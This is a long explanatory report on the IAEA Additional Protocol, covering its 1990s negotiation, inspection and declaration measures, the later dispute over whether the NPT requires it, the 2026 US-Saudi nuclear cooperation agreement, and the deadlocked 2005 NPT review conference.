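In June 1996 the board debated a draft of the protocol for twelve hours over two days. Twenty-eight of the 32 states that took part raised the question of universality, meaning whether the new measures would also apply to states with nuclear weapons. Algeria complained that developing countries would again carry most of the burden. Japan wanted a legal document under which all states shared the responsibility equally, and Italy made a similar appeal on behalf of the European Union. Brazil proposed that no protocol should take effect until 50 or 60 states had concluded one.

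The United States, Britain and France offered to accept some of the measures at civil plants they had already opened to inspection, and Russia said it would consider doing so. China was more reluctant. India and Pakistan rejected any extension of the measures to states that, like them, were outside the NPT. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the protocol could not have won approval if the nuclear-weapon states had been unwilling to take part.

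This is good evidence that resentment of unequal rules extended to American allies with large nuclear industries. But governments also had practical objections. Brazil pointed out that one of its nuclear installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which might be open to inspection. Developing states worried that the cost would reduce the IAEA's technical aid. These concerns would probably have slowed the negotiations even if the nuclear-weapon states had accepted identical terms.

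The board set up a drafting committee, and 61 states took part. The committee finished in April 1997, and the board approved the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May. The IAEA published it as document INFCIRC/540.

### A wider declaration

The IAEA (2026) text is a model, and a state with a comprehensive agreement must accept all of its measures if it concludes a protocol. Article 2 requires the state to send an expanded declaration, much of which addresses the gaps that Iraq had used. It includes:

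- every building on each nuclear site, with its use and a map of the site;
- uranium mines and ore-processing plants, and stocks of impure uranium above certain amounts;
- government-controlled research on making or processing nuclear fuel, even if it uses no nuclear material;
- factories that make certain specialised equipment, and the scale of their operations;
- exports of listed nuclear equipment, and confirmation of imports if the IAEA asks;
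- approved plans for developing the nuclear industry over the next ten years.

States must provide most of the information within 180 days of the protocol taking effect and update it by 15 May each year. They report equipment exports every quarter. For privately controlled research, the state must only make "every reasonable effort" to provide information, and only about the most sensitive work, such as enrichment.

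An annex lists fifteen manufacturing and construction activities that states must declare. Mayhew (2023) describes these as chokepoints in producing material for weapons. They include making centrifuge parts, heavy water for certain reactors, and machines that chop up used fuel so a plant can extract its plutonium.

### Access at 24 hours' or two hours' notice

The protocol's term for the new visits is "complementary access". The IAEA may not use them to check the whole declaration "mechanistically or systematically". Articles 4 and 5 set different conditions for different places:

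| Place | Grounds for access | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on a declared nuclear site | A selective check for undeclared material or activities | 24 hours, or two hours during another inspection of the site |
| Declared mines, ore plants and certain other material outside normal inspection | A selective check for undeclared material or activities | 24 hours |
| Closed-down nuclear plants | Confirming that they are out of use | 24 hours, or two hours during another inspection of the site |
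| Declared equipment factories and research sites away from a nuclear site | Resolving a question or inconsistency | 24 hours |
| Any other location the IAEA specifies | Resolving a question or inconsistency, starting with environmental samples | 24 hours |

In exceptional circumstances the notice can be shorter than two hours. The IAEA must give its reasons for a visit in writing. When it has a question, it must let the government explain before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Government officials may accompany inspectors but must not delay them.

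Inspectors are therefore much more likely to find hidden work on a declared site than elsewhere. At Tuwaitha, they could have asked to see an unfamiliar building while checking the reactors. They would have needed a reason to suspect one of Iraq's remote plants before they could visit it.

Environmental sampling is probably the protocol's most powerful technique. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories analyse the particles they pick up. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium tends to leave traces that are hard to remove, and their composition can show what a plant has been used for. The IAEA first used the method in Iraq, and then to check North Korea's account of its plutonium. The protocol allows the agency to take samples at specific locations, including ones the state has not declared. Sampling a whole region for traces of a hidden plant would need separate approval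 from the board.

Article 7 lets a state ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, information useful to bomb-makers, or the safety and security of a plant. Officials might cover a control panel or agree on a route through a factory. These arrangements must still let inspectors establish that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity at the site. The IAEA's advisers had recommended borrowing the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had to reconcile inspections with industrial secrecy.

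### The broader conclusion

If a state has only a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA can normally conclude that the state's *declared* nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has a protocol in force, the IAEA can reach the "broader conclusion" that *all* of the state's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, if it finds no sign of undeclared material or activities.

The IAEA draws this conclusion only after evaluating the state's whole nuclear programme, comparing declarations with inspection results, trade data and public information, and it reviews the conclusion every year. It can then reduce some routine inspections at declared plants, which gives states with large nuclear industries a practical reason to join. The conclusion cannot prove that nothing is hidden, but a lack of evidence means more when inspectors have had better opportunities to find it.

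### A hidden centrifuge workshop

Suppose a government builds gas centrifuges in a workshop in an industrial district, far from any declared nuclear site. These machines enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed in cylinders called rotors. The workshop makes the rotor tubes and assembles the machines, but no uranium enters the building.

**With a comprehensive agreement alone,** the government has no duty to report the workshop, because the workshop holds no nuclear material. Inspectors visiting the country's reactors have no routine right to see it. If an intelligence agency told the IAEA about the workshop, the IAEA could ask questions or request a special inspection, but the government could truthfully say that it had broken no reporting rule. Inspectors would probably learn nothing until the centrifuges reached an enrichment plant, and then only if the government declared that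 plant.

**With the protocol,** the government has to declare the workshop. The IAEA's *1998 Protocol Addl to Safeguards Agreement Annexes* (1998) lists the manufacture of rotor tubes and the assembly of gas centrifuges first among the activities to report. If the government complies, inspectors learn where the workshop is and roughly how much it produces. They can compare its output with what the country's enrichment plants need. If the workshop made 2,000 machines a year and the only declared plant needed 500, the IAEA could ask where the rest had gone. It could then visit at 24 hours' notice and examine production and shipping records.

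If the government leaves the workshop out of its declaration, it now violates the protocol. Inspectors still need a clue that the workshop exists, which might come from another state with a protocol, in an export report showing a sale of centrifuge bearings or motors. The IAEA could ask the importing government to confirm the purchase, which the government must do within 60 days, and then ask what the parts were for.

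If the answer was unconvincing and other information pointed to the workshop, inspectors could request access to take samples. The samples would probably be clean, because the building had never held uranium. If the samples did not settle the question, inspectors could look around and use radiation detectors, and any rotors or balancing machines they found would be hard to explain away.

If the government claimed that it could not provide access, it would have to make every reasonable effort to help in other ways, such as by letting inspectors take samples nearby. Kerr and Nikitin note that if it simply refused, the director general could call for a special inspection. The IAEA would then be in the same position as it was with North Korea, though with better evidence that the government was breaking its obligations.

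The protocol makes the biggest difference when the government is honest or careless. Catching a government that cheats carefully depends heavily on what other governments know and are willing to share. In the year before the Gulf War, some governments were tracking and intercepting Iraq's secret purchases for its centrifuge programme, but they did not give the IAEA their evidence.

### Work on the weapon itself

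To turn enriched uranium or plutonium into a bomb, a state also has to design the device, shape explosives to compress the material, and test the components. Much of this work can be done without nuclear material, and the protocol covers it poorly.

During the 93+2 discussions, the United States wanted the declaration to include research on high explosives, advanced lasers and advanced materials. In early drafts, the IAEA's staff also considered "dual-use" equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The final lists of manufacturing activities and exports contain no dual-use items and nothing specific to building a weapon. An explosives laboratory working on a bomb design would therefore have nothing to report under either list, and a supplier would not have to report selling ordinary machine tools or high-strength steel to the hidden centrifuge workshop.

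Kerr and Nikitin point out that both kinds of agreement do allow inspectors access to military sites for safeguards purposes. But the IAEA would need a question connected to nuclear material or to the state's declaration, and environmental samples reveal little about experiments that use neither uranium nor plutonium. The omission made the protocol more acceptable to industry, but it left detection of the last stage of a weapons programme largely to intelligence agencies.

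### The nuclear-weapon states' own protocols

The model's foreword lets each nuclear-weapon state choose which measures to accept. All five have concluded protocols, but none has accepted the same obligations as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024) compares their contents, and the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) gives the dates:

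| State | In force | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| China | March 2002 | Reports on nuclear trade and cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon states; no physical access |
| France | April 2004 | Applies to activities linked to non-nuclear-weapon states |
| Britain | April 2004; new version December 2020 | Applies to activities linked to non-nuclear-weapon states |
| Russia | October 2007 | Reports on nuclear trade and cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon states; no physical access |
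| United States | January 2009 | Follows most of the model, with a national security exclusion |

The American protocol is the broadest of the five. It lets the United States exclude activities of direct national security significance and decide when and where to use managed access. Britain and France have no such exclusion, but they have less need of one because their protocols are narrower.

These limits have the same technical defence as the exemption from comprehensive agreements, which is that the nuclear-weapon states have not promised to forgo nuclear weapons, so inspectors have no such promise to check. The IAEA can still use these states' reports to detect suspicious trade with other countries, and visits to American sites can help it develop techniques for use elsewhere.

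This defence does not remove the difference in burden. Japan must declare a company that makes centrifuge rotors for a domestic plant, while Russia need not declare a company doing the same work for a Russian plant. By September 2026, 144 states had nevertheless ratified additional protocols, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), though a few with significant nuclear programmes, including Brazil, Argentina and Egypt, had not.

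## 1998 to 2026: the dispute over making the Additional Protocol compulsory

The IAEA cannot impose an Additional Protocol on a state without its consent, but governments have argued since the late 1990s about whether the NPT obliges its members to conclude one. Under Article III, each non-nuclear-weapon state accepts inspections through an agreement with the IAEA, in accordance with the IAEA's statute and "the Agency's safeguards system". Since 1971, states have met this duty by concluding a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Governments disagree about whether that is still enough now that the safeguards system includes the Additional Protocol, which was designed to find what inspections under the earlier agreements missed.

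If Article III of the NPT now requires the protocol, dozens of states that have not adopted it have been violating the treaty for years. Otherwise, they have met their obligations under the treaty, and the protocol is a voluntary addition that they can withhold or trade.

### The case that Article III requires it

The legal argument starts with the words "safeguards system", which Article III does not tie to any date. When the NPT took effect in 1970, the model comprehensive agreement did not yet exist, so the drafters presumably expected the system to develop. The purpose of Article III also supports this reading. Inspections are supposed to verify that a state keeps its promise not to build nuclear weapons, and a state can break that promise with undeclared material, as Iraq tried to do.

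The practical argument for making the Additional Protocol compulsory comes from the IAEA. The agency says it can give credible assurance about undeclared material and activities only where both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol are in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

Australia, which brought the first Additional Protocol into force in December 1997, works on inspection issues with the Vienna Group of Ten, a group of eleven mostly Western governments. In a working paper, *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), the group asked the next review conference to affirm that a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol together are "the current verification standard pursuant to article III (1)". It also wanted every exporter to require a protocol before agreeing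 to new nuclear supplies.

The United States pushed for the protocol in the 1990s and then urged every state to adopt it. In 2020 President Trump told the IAEA's members that universal adoption would help make it a "universal nonproliferation standard". The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) quotes that message to criticize his administration.

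Calling the protocol a standard is weaker than calling it a legal obligation. The Vienna Group of Ten described states without a comprehensive safeguards agreement as having "yet to fulfil their obligations", but only urged states without a protocol to conclude one. Even the Arms Control Association, a committed advocate of universal adoption, accepts in *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) that the NPT does not require the protocol.

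Widespread adoption of the Additional Protocol could in principle change what Article III means. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the way parties apply a treaty affects its interpretation if their conduct establishes that they agree on its meaning. But a state can accept the protocol without agreeing that Article III requires it to.

The IAEA also acts as though it needs states' consent. In 2005 its board tightened the terms of the small quantities protocol, which suspends many inspection rules for states with very little nuclear material. States with the old version kept it until they agreed to a change, and in 2024 the Vienna Group was still urging the last of them to agree.

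A narrower rule seems easier to defend. The board could require any state concluding its first safeguards agreement to accept the protocol too, since such a state has no earlier agreement to rely on. This would affect few states, because at the end of 2024 only Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan had no comprehensive agreement in force.

### The non-aligned states' answer

The NAM members of the NPT set out their position in two working papers in April 2025. In *Safeguards* (2025), the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties asks for a clear distinction between legal obligations and voluntary confidence-building measures, and insists that the voluntary measures "shall not be turned into legal safeguards obligations". It argues that these states have already renounced nuclear weapons, so extra inspection measures should not reduce or put conditions on their rights. It also warns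 the IAEA against acting beyond its legal powers.

The companion paper, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties' *Verification* (2025), rejects restrictions on nuclear exports to any NPT member with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. This contradicts the Vienna Group's proposal. If exporters require an Additional Protocol before selling a reactor, a state that wants nuclear power has to accept one regardless of what Article III requires.

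Both papers also call on the nuclear-weapon states to accept "full-scope safeguards", meaning inspections at all their nuclear facilities. In Article I, these five states promised not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and inspections could help verify that. This gives the NAM a reasonable reply to the usual defence that the five have made no promise for inspectors to check. Inspections could also provide baseline figures for disarmament and keep more civil material out of weapons.

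These benefits would be real, but not equivalent to those of inspections in a non-nuclear-weapon state. An inspector who accounted for all of Russia's civil uranium would still know little about its existing warheads. Unless its members agreed to increase its budget, the IAEA would also have to pay for work at a great many more plants from the money it already has. The NAM's demand is therefore stronger as a claim about sharing the burden than as a way of finding secret weapons programmes.

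Some governments oppose making the Additional Protocol compulsory even though they have accepted it themselves. Indonesia, which spoke for the NAM at the 2024 preparatory session, has had a protocol since 1999. South Africa's took effect in 2002, Cuba's in 2004, Nigeria's in 2007 and Viet Nam's in 2012.

### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil and Argentina point to the joint inspection agency they created in 1991, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The two countries, ABACC and the IAEA are parties to a single comprehensive agreement, so both agencies verify the same material.

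Under this arrangement, each country is inspected by the other, which has a strong interest in catching any cheating. But ABACC mainly checks the material each government has declared, and it has no access to undeclared places comparable to what the protocol provides. It is a good second check on the declarations, but it cannot replace the protocol.

Brazil has also tied its refusal of the protocol to disarmament. Its 2008 National Defence Strategy ruled out any additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress in giving up their weapons. No other holdout with a large nuclear industry has linked the protocol so explicitly to the NPT's unequal bargain.

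Brazil also has practical reasons to resist the protocol. Its navy is developing a nuclear-powered submarine that would carry conventional weapons. A comprehensive agreement lets a state remove nuclear material from ordinary inspection for non-explosive military use, under special arrangements with the IAEA. Brazil began discussing such arrangements in 2022. A protocol would require it to declare more about the research and manufacturing behind its naval fuel. Brazil also wants to protect its centrifuge designs, and in 2004 it argued with the IAEA over how much of the machines inspectors could see at its Resende enrichment plant.

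Commercial secrecy cannot fully explain Brazil's refusal, because Japan, Germany and the Netherlands also have enrichment industries and accepted the protocol. It is harder to tell how much of the refusal comes from Brazil's submarine project and how much from its argument about disarmament. If the nuclear-weapon states made large cuts to their arsenals, Brazil would lose its stated reason for refusing, but its navy would still have submarine technology to protect.

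Argentina has less at stake in naval propulsion. It seems to have stayed out largely because accepting the protocol without Brazil would complicate their partnership.

### Egypt

Egypt says it will not accept further obligations while Israel stays outside the NPT and keeps important nuclear facilities closed to inspectors. Now that the treaty is permanent, refusing the protocol is one of the few forms of pressure Egypt has left.

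Egypt's refusal to accept the Additional Protocol has not put very effective pressure on Israel, which has stayed outside the NPT throughout. It also leaves the IAEA with less information about a country that had failed to declare nuclear experiments, which the agency investigated in 2004 and 2005. Egypt's grievance is mainly about unequal treatment between itself and Israel, not between itself and the five nuclear-weapon states.

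### Iran

Iran has applied the protocol twice and stopped both times, without ever ratifying it. It signed in December 2003, when Britain, France and Germany were pressing it over enrichment work it had concealed. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006 and stopped after the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council.

Iran resumed applying the protocol on 16 January 2016, under the nuclear deal it had made the previous year in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018. Iran stopped applying the protocol again on 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA's status list, though some accounts give the year as 2023. The confusion may come from the deal's timetable, under which Iran was due to seek ratification in October 2023.

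The suspension came well before the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities. It followed an Iranian law of December 2020 that ordered the government to reduce inspections unless it got relief from sanctions. The timing looks much more like bargaining than a protest against discrimination, though Iranian officials often complain of discrimination. Iran offered access when it expected something in return and withdrew it when the benefits stopped.

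### The compromise wording of 2010

The 2010 review conference gave each side something. The review section of its final document leaves each state to decide whether to join, but adds that a protocol is a legal obligation once in force. The action plan "encourages" every party without a protocol to bring one into force as soon as possible and to apply it provisionally until then.

The parties adopted the action plan by consensus, but the review section was the president's own account, so a lawyer arguing for compulsion could discount its sentence about sovereign decisions. The action plan doesn't help that lawyer much, though, because states do not normally "encourage" one another to do what a treaty already requires. The 2010 text supports the NAM on the law and the Vienna Group on policy, and both have been able to cite it since.

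### Suppliers set their own conditions

Exporters could also have made the protocol compulsory by requiring it of their buyers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, agrees guidelines on selling nuclear technology. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that only states that had signed the protocol be allowed to import equipment for civil nuclear programmes. The group never adopted this condition for ordinary reactor sales.

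It did adopt a condition in 2011 for the two most sensitive technologies, enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel to extract plutonium. A supplier should authorise such exports only if the buyer has both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force. But the guidelines, as the Arms Control Association quotes them, allow the buyer, "pending this", to rely instead on suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA, "including a regional accounting and control arrangement for nuclear materials".

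The alternative fits ABACC, the regional agency of Brazil and Argentina. Both countries belong to the suppliers' group, which works by consensus, so either could have blocked a rule that excluded them. Most other states without a protocol have no regional agency to offer instead. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they have made the protocol close to a requirement for anyone who wants to buy enrichment technology openly.

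The group had already made a larger exception for India. In 1992 its members had agreed not to sell nuclear plants or fuel to any country that the NPT does not define as a nuclear-weapon state, unless all of that country's nuclear activities were open to inspection. India did not qualify because it kept inspectors out of its military plants. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India from the rule. In return, India made several promises, including to allow inspections at its designated civil plants and to accept an Additional Protocol.

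India's protocol took effect in July 2014. India was not obliged to accept the full model because it had not joined the NPT, and critics consider its version weak. The exemption brought more Indian reactors under inspection, but it also gave a state that had built nuclear weapons access to trade that NPT members had received for renouncing them. No American company has sold India a reactor since the deal, so the commercial gain for the United States was smaller than its government had suggested.

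The NAM's safeguards paper does not name India, but it says that any nuclear supply to a state outside the NPT should depend on strict observance of the treaty and comprehensive safeguards. This complaint is harder to answer than the one about the nuclear-weapon states' inspections. Article III of the treaty makes the difference in inspections explicit, whereas the suppliers created the Indian exception forty years later, for a country the United States wanted as a partner.

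### The state-level concept

From the mid-2000s, the IAEA also changed how it planned inspections under existing agreements. Until then, it had mostly applied the same checks to all plants of the same type. Under its "state-level concept", it looks at a country's nuclear activities as a whole, works out how that country could obtain material for a bomb, and chooses the checks that would best detect each route. Two countries with identical reactors could therefore receive different inspections if only one also had an enrichment industry.

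The concept became controversial in 2012 and 2013. Russia led the criticism, and Brazil, Argentina, Iran and others shared some of its concerns. They worried that IAEA staff would have too much discretion, that intelligence from other governments might sway the staff's judgement, and that states without a protocol would gradually face measures they had not agreed to. In 2014 the IAEA published a longer explanation, which said that the concept gave it no new legal powers.

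The two sides still describe the practice differently. The Vienna Group welcomed it in 2024 as part of the development of the safeguards system. The NAM's 2025 paper quotes an IAEA resolution that requires close consultation with the state concerned and that state's agreement on practical arrangements for any inspection measures not already in place.

There is a good case for the IAEA's approach, because inspecting every country in the same way wastes effort on plants that pose little risk. But equal treatment is easier to verify when every country gets the same checks. A government that is inspected more than its neighbour has to trust that the reason is technical, and some of the governments objecting to the approach already thought powerful states had too much influence over the IAEA.

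### Who adopted the protocol, and why

The IAEA's entry-into-force dates put about 103 protocols in force at the end of 2010, counting Britain's original one. By the end of 2024 there were 143. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's figures divide the 188 non-nuclear-armed states as follows:

| Agreements in force at the end of 2024 | States |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol | 137 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 47 |
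| Neither | 4 |

The number of states with an Additional Protocol had reached 144 by September 2026. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states without one, so the latest state to be added is almost certainly not nuclear-armed. That would bring the number of states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol to 138.

Adoption has slowed a great deal. Ten protocols took effect in 2011, but only seven did in the four years from 2021 to 2024. The remaining governments do not necessarily all object in principle. By the end of 2024, twelve states had signed a protocol without bringing it into force. They include Iran, but also Kiribati, which signed in 2004 and has no nuclear industry and probably few officials available to handle the paperwork.

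In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons credits the United States with much of the spread of nuclear rules. She argues that American officials spent decades persuading other governments to join agreements, including the protocol. Governments closely tied to the American-led order usually needed little persuasion, while others required more effort, from repeated diplomatic visits to rewards and threats.

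The IAEA's dates are consistent with American persuasion in several cases. Libya signed in March 2004, less than three months after agreeing with the United States and Britain to give up its weapons programme. The United Arab Emirates signed in April 2009, while concluding a nuclear cooperation agreement with Washington. But Cuba brought its protocol into force in June 2004, when it had little reason to do the United States a favour. Fifteen European Union members brought theirs into force on the same day in April 2004, through arrangements with Euratom, the EU's own nuclear agency. American persuasion explains a good deal of the record, along with European coordination and the prospect of fewer routine inspections at declared plants.

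If Gibbons is right, how many states adopt an Additional Protocol depends less on what Article III means than on whether the United States keeps asking them to. By November 2025, the United States had stopped insisting that Saudi Arabia adopt one.

### The US-Saudi agreement

On 22 July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia announced a nuclear cooperation agreement, which American companies need before they can sell reactors and fuel to the kingdom. Talks had stalled for more than a decade, mainly because Saudi Arabia refused to accept the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment and reprocessing. The United Arab Emirates had accepted both conditions in 2009. *What We Know About the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Leber and Menton, 2026) reports that Saudi officials insisted on better terms than the UAE's.

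They got them. The agreement does not require a protocol, and opens a path to enrichment in Saudi Arabia after a two-year joint study, if both governments then agree. In place of the protocol, a separate bilateral agreement gives the IAEA additional powers at "covered sites", where the two countries work together. The IAEA's board must approve the arrangement before cooperation starts. The Arms Control Association's analyses allow a comparison:

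| Measure | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi bilateral agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | The whole country | Covered sites |
| Minimum notice | 24 hours, or two hours during another inspection of the site | The same, at covered sites |
| Undeclared locations | Access to resolve a question | No assured access; the two governments consult the IAEA |
| Research without nuclear material | Declaration required, with access to resolve questions | No access |
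| Uranium mines and mills | Declaration and access | Apparently not covered if Saudi Arabia operates them alone |
| Environmental samples | At specific locations anywhere; wider areas with the board's approval | At covered sites only |

The administration defends the arrangement as strong. In the Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the agreements "uphold the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". Officials have also said that the bilateral safeguards more than make up for any shortcomings. According to an administration memo described in NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*, the agreement does not oblige the United States to transfer enrichment or other fuel technology. The administration expects billions of dollars in business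 and a chance to keep Chinese and Russian suppliers out of the Saudi market.

The published text partly won over at least one outside expert, Nephew (2026), who viewed it more favourably in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* than early reports had encouraged.

Critics reply that the bilateral agreement is strongest at the sites that pose the least danger, since American companies and inspectors will already be there. A Saudi centrifuge workshop elsewhere that held no uranium would escape reporting, much as Iraq's workshops did before 1991. This gap matters more in Saudi Arabia than in most countries because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that the kingdom would seek a nuclear weapon if Iran got one. There is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its NPT obligations.

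The critics' point about wide-area sampling is weaker, since even under a normal protocol the IAEA would need further approval from its board to use that technique. Their objection about undeclared locations is much stronger, because the protocol was meant mainly to find hidden nuclear work, and the bilateral agreement does little to help with that.

They also worry about the precedent, because other suppliers could claim a similar exception for their own partners. The 2011 guidelines would normally require a protocol before any transfer of enrichment technology. The guidelines allow "appropriate safeguards agreements" as a substitute "pending" a protocol, and Washington might argue that a bilateral agreement carried out by the IAEA qualifies. But Saudi Arabia has made no commitment to conclude a protocol. The administration's public assessment of the deal does not address this conflict with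 the guidelines.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear proliferation expert at Harvard, told NPR that Iran would be less willing to accept intrusive inspections if Saudi Arabia did not have to accept them. The Emirates may have a more immediate complaint, because they can reopen the restrictions in their agreement with the United States if another country in the region gets easier terms.

The deal's defenders can fairly say that extra inspections at some sites are better than none, and that Saudi Arabia had resisted the protocol for years. They can also point to older American cooperation agreements with Argentina and Brazil, which did not require the protocol. The comparison is imperfect because those countries already had ABACC and the protocol was new then. The critics doubt that Russia or China would have taken America's place. Neither has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and both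 belong to the group that adopted the 2011 condition.

A US law passed for the 2020 budget year restricts agreements with countries that have no protocol, but lets the president go ahead after sending Congress a justification. The administration submitted such a justification in November 2025. As a senator, Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, co-wrote a bill with the Democrat Edward Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to adopt a protocol, but it did not pass.

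The day after the announcement, Trump said approval was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel (Davenport 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). The text he sent to Congress on 24 August contains no such condition.

Congress had 90 days to review the agreement, not counting longer recesses, and could stop it only by passing a joint resolution. House Democrats introduced one in September. Markey and fellow Democratic senator Jeff Merkley introduced a second in October, and on 1 December they expected a Senate vote within days. Zengerle (2026), in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, thought the resolution was unlikely to win majorities in both chambers. If it did, Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

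The deal should take effect later in December, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). But Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and the new Congress could still use legislation, oversight and its control of the budget to make the agreement harder to carry out.

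## 2005: a review conference that could not agree its agenda

The 2005 review conference ran from 2 to 27 May in New York. Delegates spent most of that time arguing about which of their earlier promises to review. The disarmament analyst Rebecca Johnson (2005), in *Politics and Protection*, reports that 153 of the treaty's 188 parties attended. On the last day they adopted a "final document" that listed little more than the participants, officials and meetings.

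### Did the promises of 2000 still count?

The quarrel began with the thirteen disarmament steps of 2000. The Clinton administration had accepted them, but the Bush administration opposed the test ban treaty, withdrew from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and explored new types of nuclear weapon. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Meeting Sputters* (2005) says that all three policies went against the steps, and that the other four nuclear-weapon states had also ignored or played down some of them.

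In April 2005 Stephen Rademaker, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, explained the American position to Boese and Pomper (*Interview with Assistant Secretary of State Stephen Rademaker*). He called the steps a statement of views "relevant to the year 2000". He said that the actual obligation was Article VI and that the United States was meeting it, because a 2002 treaty with Russia would cut its deployed strategic warheads by two-thirds. He wanted the conference to focus on violations. Since 2000 North Korea had announced its withdrawal, inspectors had documented 18 years of concealment by Iran, and Libya had admitted to a secret weapons programme. He also said the conference could succeed without a final document.

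The cuts were large and the violations serious, but the United States was asking other states to accept stricter rules while treating its own promises from five years earlier as out of date. A government considering new inspection duties could reasonably wonder how long anything it got in return would last.

At a preparatory meeting in 2004, the United States would not let the agenda mention the outcome of the 2000 conference, and the New Agenda Coalition and others would not accept an agenda that left it out. The meeting's Indonesian chair suggested listing by date every conference that had reached an agreement: 1975, 1985, 1995 and 2000. The United States rejected this, then accepted it shortly before the 2005 conference opened. By then Egypt was insisting on a specific reference to 1995 and 2000, and it rejected the list. This left Egypt worse off, because the next draft did not mention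 2000.

### "Decisions", "resolution" and "outcomes"

The disputed agenda item also determined which subjects went to which committee. The committees therefore could not start work on 4 May as planned (Johnson 2005, *Decisions, resolution and outcomes*).

The conference president, the Brazilian diplomat Sérgio Duarte, proposed an agenda without dates and an accompanying statement that the review would take place "in the light of the decisions and the resolution of previous Conferences". Egypt objected on 6 May. It wanted to replace "in the light of" with "taking into account" and to add the word "outcomes", according to Arms Control Today's *Divisions Foil NPT Review Conference* (2005).

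The word "outcomes" probably mattered because the two earlier conferences had recorded their agreements differently. The 1995 conference adopted decisions and a resolution on the Middle East, whereas the thirteen steps of 2000 were part of a final document. Read narrowly, Duarte's wording covered the 1995 agreements but left out those of 2000. Egypt had already secured the word "resolution", so it seems to have made its new demand to protect the disarmament steps. It also had a regional motive, since the 2000 document named Israel as the only state in the Middle East outside the NPT.

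Duarte suspended the meeting and consulted delegations privately for several more days instead of putting Egypt's amendment to the whole conference, where the United States would have had to explain its objection in public. On 11 May, in the second week, the parties adopted the agenda with an asterisk next to the disputed item.

The asterisk pointed to Duarte's statement. Malaysia, speaking for the NAM, then read out a statement saying that the review would also follow "the decision of the 2000 Review Conference to adopt by consensus its Final Document". This wording treated the Final Document as a "decision", which brought it within Duarte's formula. The NAM believed that the asterisk referred to both statements.

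Britain challenged this in the last week, when UN staff printed both statements in the draft record. The British ambassador, John Freeman, insisted that the asterisk referred only to Duarte's statement. Several Western diplomats said privately that they were happy with the staff's version, but Britain coordinated the Western group and had reportedly given its members a different account of the deal. After a long argument, the conference kept Duarte's statement in its report and dropped the NAM's. The asterisk had allowed work to begin without settling whether the promises of 2000 still applied.

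### Another week on security assurances

The parties then had to set up "subsidiary bodies", smaller groups to discuss particular subjects within the three main committees. The NAM wanted one for disarmament steps and another for the binding negative security assurances missing from the NPT. Under pressure from Duarte, it accepted a single body for both. The United States then objected to any mention of security assurances in that body's title or mandate.

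The parties agreed on the committees on 18 May, in the third week, and the disarmament committee's mandate mentioned security assurances. In a 2006 interview with du Preez, *Keeping the NPT Together*, Duarte called this one of the conference's few steps forward, because the committee's formal mandate had never included them before.

Few senior diplomats had expected trouble over this. In *The 2005 NPT Review Conference*, Potter (2005) recalls that at a Geneva dinner for a dozen key representatives, less than three months before the conference, many of them thought the question of subsidiary bodies was a "silly one". Potter, who attended the conference as an adviser to Kyrgyzstan, adds that few of these representatives had been to a review conference before.

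The committees began substantive discussions on 19 May and finished on 25 May, which gave them five working days to cover disarmament, inspections, nuclear energy, the Middle East, terrorism and withdrawal from the treaty.

### Who blocked what

Most of the drafts never left the committees. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Selected Documents and Statements from the Review* (2005) reproduces them, and Johnson describes what happened to each:

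| Draft | Main contents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament and security assurances | Further cuts, no new types of weapon, work towards binding assurances | Reached Duarte without agreement, and he took it no further |
| Regional issues | Iran, Israel, India and Pakistan | Iran and Egypt blocked it |
| Inspections | The Additional Protocol and export controls | Fell with the regional draft |
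| Withdrawal | Consequences for a state that leaves the treaty | Egypt blocked it |
| Nuclear energy | Civil cooperation, safety and fuel | The United States blocked it |

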